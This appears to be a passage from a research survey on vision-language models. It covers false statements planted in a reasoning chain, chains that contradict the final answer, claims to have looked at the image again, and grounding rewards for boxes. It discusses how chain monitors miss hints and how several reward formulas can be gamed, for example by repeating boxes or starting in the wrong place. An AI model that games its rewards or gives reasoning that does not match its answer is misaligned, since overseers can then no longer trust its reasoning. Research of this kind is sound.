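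Blocking attention gave a similar result, which is stronger evidence than measuring attention. When Zhang blocked all text tokens from attending to the image, 27 to 54 percent of direct answers changed, depending on the model. When the model answered after a reasoning chain with its concluding sentence removed, the same block changed only 2 to 9 percent of answers. Blocking attention to the chain's last spatial statement instead changed 10 to 24 percent, so by that point the answers depended more on that statement than on the image.

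## Why models keep a false statement they have written

In Zhang's experiments with overlapping shapes, the answer came to depend more on the chain's last spatial statement than on the image. This is harmful only if the statement is false, and even then the model can still check it against the image, which remains in its context. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) wrote a false first sentence for the chain and measured how often models corrected it. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a sentence placed at the start of its reasoning takes the place of one it would have written.

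### One planted sentence

The experiment uses 3,000 questions, 1,000 each about charts, math problems rendered as page images, and photographs of natural scenes. Each question comes with a true and a false statement about a detail the answer depends on. For a question about the color of a tennis player's shorts, the true statement is that they are black and the false one is that they are blue. Every false statement implies a specific wrong answer, so the researchers can tell whether the model followed it.

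Ten open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters answered every question under four conditions. Their reasoning began with no planted text, the true statement, the false statement, or the neutral sentence "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."

For each model, let C be the set of questions that it answers correctly both with nothing planted and after the true statement. Two rates describe what happens on these questions after the false statement:

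recovery = (number of correct answers in C) / |C|

adoption = (number of answers in C that the false statement implies) / |C|

The remaining responses give some other wrong answer or run out of space. The table shows averages over the ten models, in percent.

| Questions | Correct after neutral sentence | Recovery | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 |
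| Rendered mathematics | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 |

The neutral sentence is the right baseline because each model gave only one sampled response per condition, so C includes some lucky answers that the model would get wrong on a second attempt. Against this baseline, the false statement lowered accuracy on natural scenes by about 44 points rather than 50.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84.0 percent of natural scenes and almost always on charts and mathematics, while ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on 16.2 percent of natural scenes and about half of the mathematical problems.

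Unclear pictures are not the main reason models keep a false statement. Average recovery was only 56.5 percent even on the 544 scenes that all ten models answered correctly when no false statement was planted. It was 47.5 percent on scenes where the model had given its correct answer a probability of at least 0.99, but that figure is less informative because a high probability may not mean the picture was clear. Once a reasoning model has written a chain that concludes "black", the answer "black" is nearly certain, however hard the picture was to read.

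Lyu and colleagues suggest that models do better on charts and mathematics because a false number clashes with the printed evidence, whereas in a natural scene blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. Another possible reason is that the planted sentence usually states the whole answer on natural scenes but only one of several quantities in a calculation. The chart results are evidence against this, because models recovered more often when the question asked for a single value (74.4 percent) than when it required several steps (67.7 percent).

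### The same evidence in words

A model may keep a false statement because it defers to its earlier text no matter what contradicts it, or because it has particular trouble checking text against a picture. To find out which, Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with a description of the scene, the chart's data table or the original text of the problem. They compared the image and text versions of questions that a model solved in both forms.

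On natural scenes, recovery rose from 50 percent with the image to 86 percent with the text. The gains were smaller on charts (69 to 79 percent) and mathematics (78 to 87 percent). Qwen3.5-9B went from 40 to 95 percent on natural scenes. On natural scenes, only Qwen3.6-35B did worse with the text, falling from 59 to 52 percent.

A text description makes the check easier because the model doesn't have to perceive the detail itself, and the evidence is in the same form as the claim. When InternVL3.5-8B received a description of a "short-haired blond skateboarder", it detected the conflict with the planted sentence "The boy's hair is long." When given the photograph, it answered "long" straight away.

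Some descriptions were also unusually explicit because the researchers wrote them without looking at the questions, then added a clause if the relevant detail was missing. Of the 500 cases where they recorded this, 110 needed the clause. The gap between text and image was 48.7 points for those and 30.5 points for the other 390, so the clause enlarges the gap but does not create it.

### Wording, placement and model size

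Models are less likely to correct the planted sentence when it is worded as an observation. Lyu and colleagues added "Looking at the image", a phrase that might reassure a reader, to the start of the sentence and retested 1,500 of the questions. On average, recovery fell by a further 12 points on natural scenes, 8 on charts and 24 on mathematics.

Presenting the sentence as a condition given by the problem lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery on natural scenes by 40.4 points and raised Kimi-VL-A3B's by 37.6.

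Moving the false sentence from the reasoning to the user's prompt also raised recovery in some models and lowered it in others. Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery on natural scenes rose from 17 to 64 percent, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84 to 37 percent. The average over all ten models rose only slightly, from 47.1 to 51.5 percent. A model's resistance to misleading prompts is therefore a poor predictor of whether it checks its own reasoning.

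Larger models recovered somewhat more often. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the recovery rate on natural scenes was 14 percent with two billion parameters, 37 percent with four and with nine billion, and 50 percent with 35 billion. The largest model also differs in design, since it uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token. When the evidence was text, even the four-billion-parameter model recovered in 89 percent of cases.

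### Misleading captions

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also compares false text in the prompt with false text in the reasoning. It tests five open models on questions about counting and spatial relations. Other groups had built these models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning.

The false text follows a template. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gives the example of a question about how many chairs are in a picture. The caption in the prompt reads "This is an image with five chairs", and the planted reasoning restates the question, then claims that the image displays five chairs.

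Incorrect captions and incorrect reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. Adding "But I might be wrong" to the caption or "But I think" to the reasoning recovered part of the loss. When the researchers repeated the test with correct captions and correct reasoning, the text raised accuracy and the added doubt lowered it. The models apparently responded much more to how confident the text sounded than to whether the image supported it.

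Adding the option "I'm not sure" did not help. The models chose it in at most about 12 percent of cases on average, and accuracy tended to fall. Under false reasoning, two of the models gave the correct option a probability close to zero, so they were confidently wrong rather than undecided.

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most robust. They still made errors when they tried to reconcile the caption with the picture, such as calling a cooler a "bucket". The comparison is not quite fair for false reasoning, because outsiders cannot write into these models' reasoning, so the researchers told them in the prompt to begin with the false sentence.

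### Right answers after a false chain

Models that reach the right answer despite writing a false statement usually do not correct it in writing. Lyu and colleagues had Claude and Gemini label 3,000 reasoning chains that began with a false statement. Among the chains that led to the right answer, Claude labeled 21 percent as containing an explicit correction, and Gemini labeled 26 percent. More than half used the true fact without mentioning the false one. Most of the rest built on the false statement but still reached the right answer.

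Lyu and colleagues also compared the answer inside the chain with the final answer in all 24,451 responses. In 2,914 of them, the chain's answer was the false one, but the final answer was right in 742 of these. The opposite change, from right to false, occurred only 22 times. These are minimum counts because only a third of the chains contained an explicit answer.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues used a judge model to compare the chain's conclusion with the final answer and found the same mismatch. Many right answers given after false reasoning contradicted the chain. The models that lost the least accuracy were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions. A model can thus stay accurate by ignoring its chain, but the user then gets a right answer with a chain that contains a false perception step and supports a different conclusion.

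### Attention to the right object

The previous section described the theory that models make mistakes because attention to the image fades. Lyu and colleagues tested whether models adopt a false statement for this reason. They fed the recorded responses back into four of the models and measured what share of attention in four middle layers went to the image over the first 100 tokens after the planted sentence.

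Four models and three kinds of question gave twelve comparisons of attention to the image between responses that recovered and responses that adopted the false answer. In nine, the difference could be due to chance. In the other three, attention to the image was 30 to 36 percent higher in the responses that recovered.

Models that adopted the false answer still attended to the right object. In 159 photographs with a box marked around the relevant object, the researchers compared the density of attention inside the box with the density elsewhere. For MiMo-VL-7B, the density was about the same whether the model adopted the false answer (3.9 times as high inside the box) or recovered (3.8 times). For InternVL3.5-8B, it was 1.5 times as high inside the box when the model adopted the false answer and 3.1 times when it recovered, so attention to the object may help that model recover.

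To test whether the models had also extracted the relevant detail, Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the true attribute, such as the color, from the model's internal vector at the end of the false sentence. For InternVL3.5-8B, the classifier did about as well as guessing from the false attribute alone. For MiMo-VL-7B, it did about 11 points better than such guessing overall, but only 5 points better when the model adopted the false statement. The true attribute may thus be hard to find in the model's internal state in the cases where it would help the model reject the false one.

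Fading attention to the picture cannot explain these failures, because the false sentence comes first, before a long chain could cause attention to fade. But it might explain how false statements get into a chain, which Lyu and colleagues did not test because they wrote the false statements themselves. Both problems could occur in a long chain. The model might mention a nonexistent fourth mug in its thirtieth sentence because it no longer uses the picture enough, then keep counting four because it never rechecks that sentence.

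### Claims to have looked again

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the image again." In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then re-examine the image. They let a model reason about an image, replaced it with a very similar one that had a different answer, added a similar "let me check" sentence and let the model continue. They made 800 such image pairs and confirmed in a human study that people can reliably see the differences.

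All 15 models did much worse with the old chain than without it. Accuracy fell from 88.8 to 34.1 percent for the largest reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, and from 81.1 to 61.3 percent for the version without reasoning training. The paper describes the higher figures as accuracy on the replacement pictures, but they match its results for the original ones. On the replacements without the old chain, the reasoning model scored 84.4 percent, so its drop is about 50 points instead of 55. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the old chain.

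The added sentence did not cause the low accuracy. When the researchers instead swapped the pictures at a point where a model had written "wait" by itself, accuracy was about the same or lower.

In ordinary use, the picture does not change, so a model is usually sensible to rely on its earlier description. The test shows only that a model's claim to have looked again is poor evidence that it did. The models were able to re-check the image. When a user's message asked the large reasoning model to do so, its accuracy returned to 85.4 percent.

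Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs in *Recompute or Reuse?* to find out which part of an old chain hinders the model. They tested 16 models, deleting either the statements of evidence (observations, numbers and deductions), an equal amount of other text, or the final answer.

Deleting the old evidence from the text made the models give the right answer for the current picture 43.8 percentage points more often than deleting other text did. Deleting the old answer had little effect. For a one-token answer, removing the evidence multiplied the odds of the current answer over the old one by about eight, while removing the old answer raised them by only 8 percent. The models evidently reused the old premises to derive the same conclusion again, rather than just copying it.

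Fan and colleagues also tested mistakes that the models had made on their own, without changing the picture. Four versions of Qwen3-VL corrected 21 to 42 percent of these errors when their faulty reasoning stayed in the context, and 46 to 61 percent when they started over. This supports the planted-sentence experiment, because the models had written the false reasoning themselves.

A model that has overcome the old chain and corrected its answer can still return to the old one. When the researchers deleted the sentences that supported the new answer and let the model continue, it returned to the old answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for models that had never had the old chain. With those sentences left in place, asking the question again brought the old answer back only about one percentage point more often than without the old chain. But when asked for a new calculation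 with the same quantity, models that had corrected their answer were right 19 percentage points less often than without the old chain. They gave the result that follows from the old premise about as rarely as they did without the chain, so the chain disrupted the calculation, but the extra errors did not come from reusing the old premise.

### Early answers that harden

A model may also settle on an answer before it has written much. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models by inserting "Answer:" after each reasoning step and recording the probability of each option. In general, the option the model finally chose was already the most probable early on, and later steps made it more probable, whether it was right or wrong.

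With no limit on the number of steps, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking settled on its right answers at a median of step 6 and on its wrong answers at a median of step 1. Settling early on a right answer is not a problem, since many questions are easy, but the model's errors tended to come from a first impression that later steps never corrected. In one geometry problem, two models mistook a pair of opposite angles for adjacent ones and then correctly applied the rule for adjacent angles.

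Even so, reasoning corrected many first answers. The table shows how two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B did on 436 multiple-choice problems from MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams. In one set the problem is written out in full, and in the other the whole problem is in the image.

| Model and form of the problem | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 |
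| Instruct, image only | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 |
| Thinking, full text | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 |
| Thinking, image only | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 |

"Inertia", the paper's word for this tendency, is too strong for these models, since they corrected about half or more of their first errors. The thinking model's first answers are also a doubtful baseline, because only 127 of 436 (29 percent) were right on the full-text problems, and guessing among four options would give 25 percent. When a model trained to reason first is forced to answer at once, its answer may be little more than a guess. Both models abandoned more right answers on the image-only problems, which suggests that long reasoning is less reliable when all the information has to come from the picture.

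The first impression can come from the prompt. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added misleading hints, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B", to image-only problems that the models usually solved. Most types of hint drew the models toward the wrong option. A second model read the reasoning chains to detect this influence. It did better on reasoning models than on the others when it was told there might be a hint, because reasoning models mentioned hints more openly. It did worse on them when it had to judge only whether the answer came from the image or from text, because their long chains worked the hint into what looked like an analysis of the picture.

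### Four remedies

If models neglect the image, increasing attention to it should help. Lyu and colleagues tried two methods of doing this on InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, and recovery changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points. But when Shi and colleagues doubled the attention to the image after a swap, one version of Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7.9 points and the other gained 18.2.

Besides using different models and tasks, the two tests changed attention differently. Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights in every layer. Lyu and colleagues' appendix describes doubling the match scores from which the weights are computed, and only in the middle layers. Doubling a score of 1 raises its contribution to the attention calculation from exp(1) ≈ 2.7 to exp(2) ≈ 7.4, but doubling a score of −1 lowers its contribution from exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 to exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. This second method can therefore reduce attention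 to some parts of the image, so its failure is weak evidence that more attention would not help.

Lyu and colleagues also added "Let me check this condition against the image" after the planted statement. This raised recovery on natural scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. On charts, it raised ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery by 29.5 points but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 14.5 points. When the planted statement was true, Qwen3.6-35B answered 79.6 percent of the chart questions correctly after the added sentence, compared with 98.9 percent after the neutral sentence. Lyu and colleagues attribute such losses to models doubting valid steps. In their printed example, however, the model confirmed the statement and answered "True" instead of calculating the difference that the question asked for.

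Fan and colleagues asked the question again and blocked attention from the new response to the old reasoning. In five Qwen models, this reduced the share of old answers from 39.2 to 3.7 percent and raised the share of right answers from 35.3 to 53.6 percent. The share of right answers is still low, given that the models had solved every one of these problems when no old reasoning was present. They found no reliable gain from asking again without the block. This is hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery that Shi and colleagues achieved with a user's message, since both teams used the same picture pairs and some of the same models.

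The best results came from training. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples in which the chain begins with a false statement, checks it against the image and reaches the right answer. As a control, they trained copies on the same questions with true statements at the start. The table gives recovery, in percent, on questions not used in training.

| Model | Original | Control | Recovery examples |
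|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |

The gain also appeared with the "Looking at the image" wording, which was not in the training examples. InternVL3.5-8B recovered on 87.3 percent of those questions, up from 43.8 percent before training. When the first sentence was true, the models still answered 96.2 and 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, so they had not simply learned to reject it.

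The comparison with the control probably overstates the benefit of the recovery examples, because many of the control models' responses ran out of space before giving an answer. For InternVL3.5-8B, 135 of 750 responses did so in the control, compared with 42 after training on recovery examples. For MiMo-VL-7B, the counts were 230 and 96. Training on recovery examples led the control by 19.5 points for InternVL3.5-8B and 25.4 for MiMo-VL-7B over all 750 questions, but by only 11.1 and 13.7 points among finished responses. Finished responses may be to easier questions, so this second comparison is also imperfect, but it suggests that part of the advantage comes from finishing the answer rather than checking the image.

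Rewarding only the final answer seems to teach models less than Lyu and colleagues' examples, which showed them how to break off and check. Zhao, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and added a true or false caption, or a true or false start to the reasoning, to 40 percent of the spatial and counting questions. Accuracy with false captions came close to its normal level, but accuracy after false reasoning improved less. They suspect that models treat a caption as extra information but treat a chain of thought as something they must continue. A reward for the final answer can also reinforce a response that ignores its own chain of thought. In Zhao, Shah and colleagues' training runs, accuracy rose while the agreement between chain and answer declined.

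## Rewarding a model for pointing to the right region

A reward for the final answer teaches a model to cite the right region only if a well-placed box makes a right answer more likely. Suppose a model answers correctly in 75 percent of rollouts with a well-placed box and 70 percent of those with a misplaced one. The average reward is 0.05 higher with the well-placed box, but each rollout's reward is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. It takes about 160 rollouts of each kind for the difference to equal its standard error, and GRPO often compares only eight rollouts per question. The signal adds up over thousands of questions, but it disappears if the model can find the answer in the full image regardless of where the box is.

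Some researchers therefore score the box itself, counting its overlap with the correct region toward the reward. A well-placed box might score 0.8 and a misplaced one 0.1, so rollouts in the same group can receive different rewards. The model must write boxes in its reasoning, and the training questions must come with the correct regions.

### Learning to write boxes

*VGR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) taught a model to write boxes by having it imitate worked examples. To look at a region more closely, the model writes four coordinates between two special markers. The software detects the closing marker and inserts image tokens for that region after it, and the model continues writing.

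The inserted tokens carry detail that the model did not have before. VGR cuts the image into up to 20 crops, and the encoder turns each crop into 576 vectors. VGR averages these in four-by-four blocks, so only 36 tokens per crop enter the context at the start. When the model selects a region, VGR averages that region's vectors in two-by-two blocks, which gives four times as many tokens for the same area.

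The 158,000 training examples came from other models. A VLM with 72 billion parameters received a question and wrote a reasoning chain, an answer and a labeled box for each important region. Each example then had to pass three checks:

- A program had to be able to read the answer and the boxes.
- The answer had to match the reference answer.
- A VLM had to confirm that the region inside each box showed what its label named.

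Only 14 percent of the examples passed. The researchers trained a smaller model on those, and 40 percent of its examples passed.

The checks do not show that a region was needed for the answer. The researchers also replaced some inaccurate answers with the reference answer and had the chain revised, so part of the data is reasoning fitted to a known result.

The model writes boxes as text, so ordinary training compares them with the reference token by token. If the correct coordinate is 0.70, then 0.69 is almost right, but its first digit after the decimal point is wrong. VGR adds a second training signal that measures the distance between the predicted box and the reference box. This raised its score on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, from 65.5 to 67.7 percent.

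Most of VGR's gain on ChartQA came from the written reasoning rather than the regions. The base model scored 58.7 percent, a version with reasoning but no inserted regions scored 66.2, and the full model scored 67.7. The paper describes the middle version as having no boxes in one table and as writing boxes but receiving no image tokens for them in another, so it is unclear what produced the last 1.5 points. The regions may matter more for small objects. VGR gained 11 to 14 points over its base models on V* Bench and HR-Bench 8K, but the test without regions covers eight other benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much the regions contributed to those gains.

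### TreeVGR's reward for overlap

Wang and colleagues first trained TreeVGR, which writes boxes as text and receives no crops, on 35,000 of VGR's examples. In 4,700 of them, they inserted a random wrong box, followed by the sentence "Wait, this box seems to be wrong". A model trained this way may be partly repeating a learned pattern when it writes such a sentence.

Reinforcement learning on 37,000 further questions came next. The reward has three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

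R = R_answer + R_format + R_IoU

R_answer is 1 for a right answer, and R_format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the required format. R_IoU compares the N boxes the model wrote, b̂₁ to b̂_N, with the M correct boxes, b₁ to b_M, in both directions:

recall = (1/M) Σₖ maxᵢ IoU(b̂ᵢ, bₖ)

precision = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ IoU(b̂ᵢ, bₖ)

R_IoU = ½ (recall + precision)

Recall matches each correct box to the written box that overlaps it most, while precision matches each written box to the correct box it overlaps most.

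Suppose two red mugs are the correct regions and the model writes three boxes. The first overlaps one mug with an IoU of 0.8, the second overlaps the other with an IoU of 0.6, and the third surrounds a bowl and overlaps neither mug. Recall is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70, and precision is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.47. The table compares these scores with those for other lists of boxes.

| Boxes written | Recall | Precision | R_IoU |
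|---|---|---|---|
| Both mugs and the bowl | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Both mugs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only the first mug | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both mugs and 20 boxes elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Averaging recall and precision favors a list with exactly the two mugs. Recall alone would not penalize extra boxes, so a model could raise its score by covering the image with them. If only precision counted, the model would do best to write only the safest box and leave out the second mug.

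The formula still has flaws. The model that names only one mug scores slightly higher than the one that names both mugs and the bowl. Repeating the best box also raises the score, because several written boxes can match the same mug. A list with the first mug twice and the second mug once has a precision of 0.73 and an R_IoU of 0.72, so it scores higher than the correct list.

The three parts are added, so a rollout with perfect boxes and a wrong answer earns 2 points, the same as one with a right answer and useless boxes.

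### TreeBench and the test of each reward

Wang and colleagues built the TreeBench benchmark alongside TreeVGR. It has 149 perception questions, about things like an object's material or color, and 256 questions that require reasoning about the objects once the model has found them. Eight experts chose or rewrote questions drafted by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or wrote new ones. They discarded any question that four other VLMs all answered correctly.

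The table shows accuracy and mean IoU in percent for models from 2025. Mean IoU is available only for models that expose their boxes.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | – |
| TreeVGR-7B | 50.4 | 44.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 46.4 | – |
| Pixel-Reasoner-7B | 39.0 | 35.7 |
| DeepEyes-7B | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TreeVGR's base model | 37.0 | – |

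All these models did badly on questions that require taking another person's viewpoint. The best score was 22.4 percent, about what guessing among four options would give.

In another test, masking every target object lowered o3's accuracy from 54.8 to 33.8 percent but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 37.0 to 31.8 percent, so the smaller model had made little use of the targets. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the correct boxes in the prompt raised its accuracy to 43.7 percent. TreeVGR scored 50.4 percent with its own, less accurate boxes, so its training seems to have taught it more than where to look. The masking test did not include TreeVGR or a control with masks in other places.

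To find out what each reward contributes, the researchers trained further versions from the same starting point.

| Version | TreeBench accuracy | TreeBench mean IoU | V* Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 39.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 |
| Answer and format rewards | 38.0 | 27.2 | 87.9 |
| The same plus precision | 45.4 | 20.6 | 89.5 |
| The same plus recall | 0.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| All rewards | 50.4 | 44.0 | 91.1 |

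Rewarding the model only for its answer and format barely improved the boxes and did not improve accuracy on TreeBench. It did improve accuracy on V* Bench, but the researchers attribute most of that gain to the training questions, many of which came from the V* training set. Adding the box reward raised the V* Bench score by another 3.2 points, or six of the 191 questions.

The version with recall but no precision kept listing boxes and never reached an answer. Its mean IoU was still the highest in the table, so this score evidently does not penalize extra boxes and can overstate the performance of a model that lists many.

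The version with precision but no recall is harder to explain. Its accuracy was 7.4 points higher than that of the version without any box reward, although its mean IoU was 6.6 points lower. More than half of the full reward's accuracy gain on TreeBench therefore appeared without any improvement in measured overlap. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to come with better boxes on perception questions, but the link was weaker on reasoning questions.

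### Matching whole steps

An overlap reward ignores the text around a box. Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *H-GRPO*, score both together. Their model writes each step as a sub-question, a sub-answer and a box, and a program compares the steps with a reference chain. The similarity of a written step and a reference step is

S = (sim_q + sim_a + e × IoU) / (2 + e)

Here sim_q is the similarity in meaning between the two sub-questions, and sim_a is the similarity in meaning between the two sub-answers, both computed with a small language model. The value of e is 1 if the reference step has a box and 0 otherwise.

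The order of steps often doesn't matter. A model can count the mugs on the right before those on the left, and a comparison in written order would punish it for that. Suppose the reference chain starts on the left and the model starts on the right, with these similarities:

| | Reference step 1 (left) | Reference step 2 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Written step 1 (right) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Written step 2 (left) | 0.70 | 0.35 |

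If the steps are paired in written order, their average similarity is (0.30 + 0.35)/2 ≈ 0.33. H-GRPO uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here has an average of (0.80 + 0.70)/2 = 0.75. Six steps can be paired in 720 ways, and the Hungarian algorithm, which gives the method its name, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

The program divides the total by the number of steps in the longer chain. A third, unmatched step would lower the score in the example from 0.75 to 0.50. This discourages padding, but it also penalizes a model that splits one reference step into two valid ones.

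The final reward multiplies the matching score by the correctness of the answer:

R = 0.1 × R_format + R_answer × max(0, S_match − 0.5)

The table compares this product with a sum, in which the answer and the steps earn points separately. The format is correct in every case.

| Answer | S_match | Reward with the product | Reward with a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Right | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
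| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the product, only a rollout with both a right answer and good steps scores high. If these four rollouts formed a group, GRPO would give the first an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training would discourage a right answer with poor steps as strongly as a wrong answer. This removes the reward for lucky answers, but it also gives no credit to a model that solves the problem in a valid way that differs from the reference, or to one that describes every mug correctly and then makes a mistake in the last sentence.

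The box also counts for only a third of a step's score. If the sub-questions have a similarity of 0.8 and the sub-answers 0.9, a step whose box misses completely still scores 1.7/3, or about 0.57, and passes the threshold of 0.5. The comparison of meanings may miss errors too, because such a language model tends to score two sentences as very similar when they differ only in "left" and "right".

Peh and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested them on three benchmarks of spatial questions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the mean IoU on CV-Bench in the last column.

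| Training | RoboSpatial | CV-Bench | EmbSpatial-Bench | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.43 | 66.83 | 47.14 | 0.257 |
| Answer and format rewards | 69.38 | 68.95 | 49.04 | 0.264 |
| Steps compared in written order | 70.28 | 69.37 | 50.85 | 0.274 |
| Hungarian matching | 70.81 | 69.33 | 51.51 | 0.281 |
| Hungarian matching without boxes | 72.23 | 69.22 | 49.04 | 0.265 |
| Written order first, then Hungarian matching | 67.82 | 69.79 | 52.34 | 0.290 |

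The version in the last row had the best boxes on all three benchmarks and the highest accuracy on two. On RoboSpatial, it was less accurate than the model with only answer and format rewards, and the version that ignored boxes was the most accurate. Hungarian matching changed accuracy by less than one point compared with matching in written order. The paper lists a single random seed, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

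Even after training, the boxes overlapped the references only modestly, and their quality was only weakly related to whether individual answers were correct. On CV-Bench, the correlation between IoU and correctness was 0.16 for the version trained with only answer and format rewards and 0.19 for the version with the best boxes. The latter explains less than 4 percent of the variation in correctness. On RoboSpatial, the correlation was slightly negative for every version.

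Peh and colleagues also masked the regions cited by the version with the best boxes. Its accuracy fell by 10.9 points on RoboSpatial, 20.3 on CV-Bench and 15.2 on EmbSpatial-Bench. These losses are large, but calculating a cite gap would also require the losses from equal masks elsewhere. Because the researchers masked only this version, the test cannot show whether the reward increased its dependence on the cited regions.

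### Citations, corrections and attention

Of three other rewards, one checks whether the model repeats boxes from earlier turns of a conversation, another whether its last box is better than its first, and the third whether its attention falls on the right part of the image.

*RegionReasoner* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with conversations of up to seven turns in which a question can refer back to an earlier answer, as in "the person next to the one you just found". The prompt contains the coordinates of the earlier region, and the reasoning chain has to cite them. The citation reward is one point for mentioning any box, plus the share of cited boxes that are required. Citing a box that isn't required halves the total.

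If one box is required, a chain that cites only that box scores 2 points. A chain that also cites an invented box scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, less than the 1 point for mentioning a box without coordinates. If two boxes are required, a chain that cites only one of them still scores the full 2 points, because the formula does not count omissions.

A second reward checks whether the chain reuses the important words from the model's own captions of the scene and the region. It compares the chain with the captions, not with the image. If a caption mentions a mug that isn't in the image and the chain repeats it, the word still counts as a match.

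The task is to find an object and draw a box around it. Further rewards score that final box. On conversations built from the RefCOCO+ collection, RegionReasoner's average precision was 80.7, against 74.8 for VisionReasoner, the single-turn method it extends. The gap grew from 1 point in the first turn to 17.7 in the seventh. Conversations average only 3.3 turns, so the seventh-turn figure comes from a small part of the data.

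Sun and colleagues credit the citation reward alone with 4.1 of the 5.9 points. But their baseline without the new rewards has exactly the scores reported for VisionReasoner. If the baseline is VisionReasoner, some of the 4.1 points may come from training on conversations instead.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SIFThinker*, reward a model for correcting itself. Their model writes a series of boxes, and the program compares the first and the last with the correct region:

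r = s_end + (s_end − s_first)

The score s averages two overlaps. One treats all the boxes as a single area, and the other pairs the boxes one to one, so several boxes can't be matched to the same object.

If two chains end with the same box, the formula gives more reward to the one with the worse first box. A model that starts at 0.6 and stays there earns 0.6, while one that starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.6 earns 1.0. A model could therefore learn to start in the wrong place to increase its reward.

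The imitation data already contain searches built backwards from the correct box. An algorithm starts with that box, enlarges it step by step and sometimes adds one or two random boxes elsewhere. It then reverses the sequence, and a VLM given the answer writes the accompanying text, so the result reads like a search that gradually closes in on the target.

Without the box reward, SIFThinker's average score on a set of visual questions fell from 0.760 to 0.695. This test removes the whole reward, so it does not separate the value of a good final box from the value of the correction.

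The third reward appeared in September 2026. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, look at the model's attention to the image instead of the boxes it writes. They take the region M̂ that receives the most attention at each reasoning step and compare it with the annotated region M:

r = ½ (|M̂ ∩ M| / |M̂| + |M̂ ∩ M| / |M|)

If the annotated region covers 40 visual tokens and the attended region covers 50, with 20 in common, the reward is ½ (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.45. As in TreeVGR, one term (here 0.4) penalizes attention that spreads too widely, and the other (0.5) penalizes attention that misses part of the target.

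The average over ten scores rose from 62.0 without this reward to 63.4 with it. The whole gain came from functional correspondence, a task in which the model finds matching parts of different objects, where accuracy rose from 20.8 to 36.9 percent. The average of the other nine scores fell slightly, from 66.6 to 66.3, and V* Bench fell from 84.3 to 82.2.

Training the model at an earlier stage to copy a teacher's attention helped more, raising the average from 57.1 to 61.8. However, a model can attend to the right region without extracting the right detail, as the false first sentences in Lyu and colleagues' work showed.

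### Cost, wrong sentences and a null result

Most of these methods need many questions with correct boxes, and drawing new boxes by hand is expensive. TreeVGR's 37,000 questions reuse boxes from existing datasets, with 30,000 questions drawing on the V* training set and 7,000 on a collection of drone photographs. Yang, Naharas and colleagues reused TreeVGR's questions. SIFThinker needed only 200 examples for reinforcement learning, but it was first trained to imitate about 50,000 examples built from datasets with boxes.

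Existing datasets mostly have boxes around objects. These boxes are less useful when the evidence is the overall trend in a chart or the absence of something. Rewards that need no boxes avoid this limitation.

H-GRPO's 10,000 reference chains were written by a model that was given each question with its answer and had to connect them in three to six steps. Three people checked 100 of the chains. A chain written this way can justify a doubtful answer. In an example included in the generation prompt, the question is how the traffic pattern is controlled, and the answer is "with solar power". The steps put boxes around a solar panel and the stop sign below it, then conclude that the panel powers the control system. The boxes may be accurate, but the conclusion is doubtful because a stop sign needs no power to control traffic.

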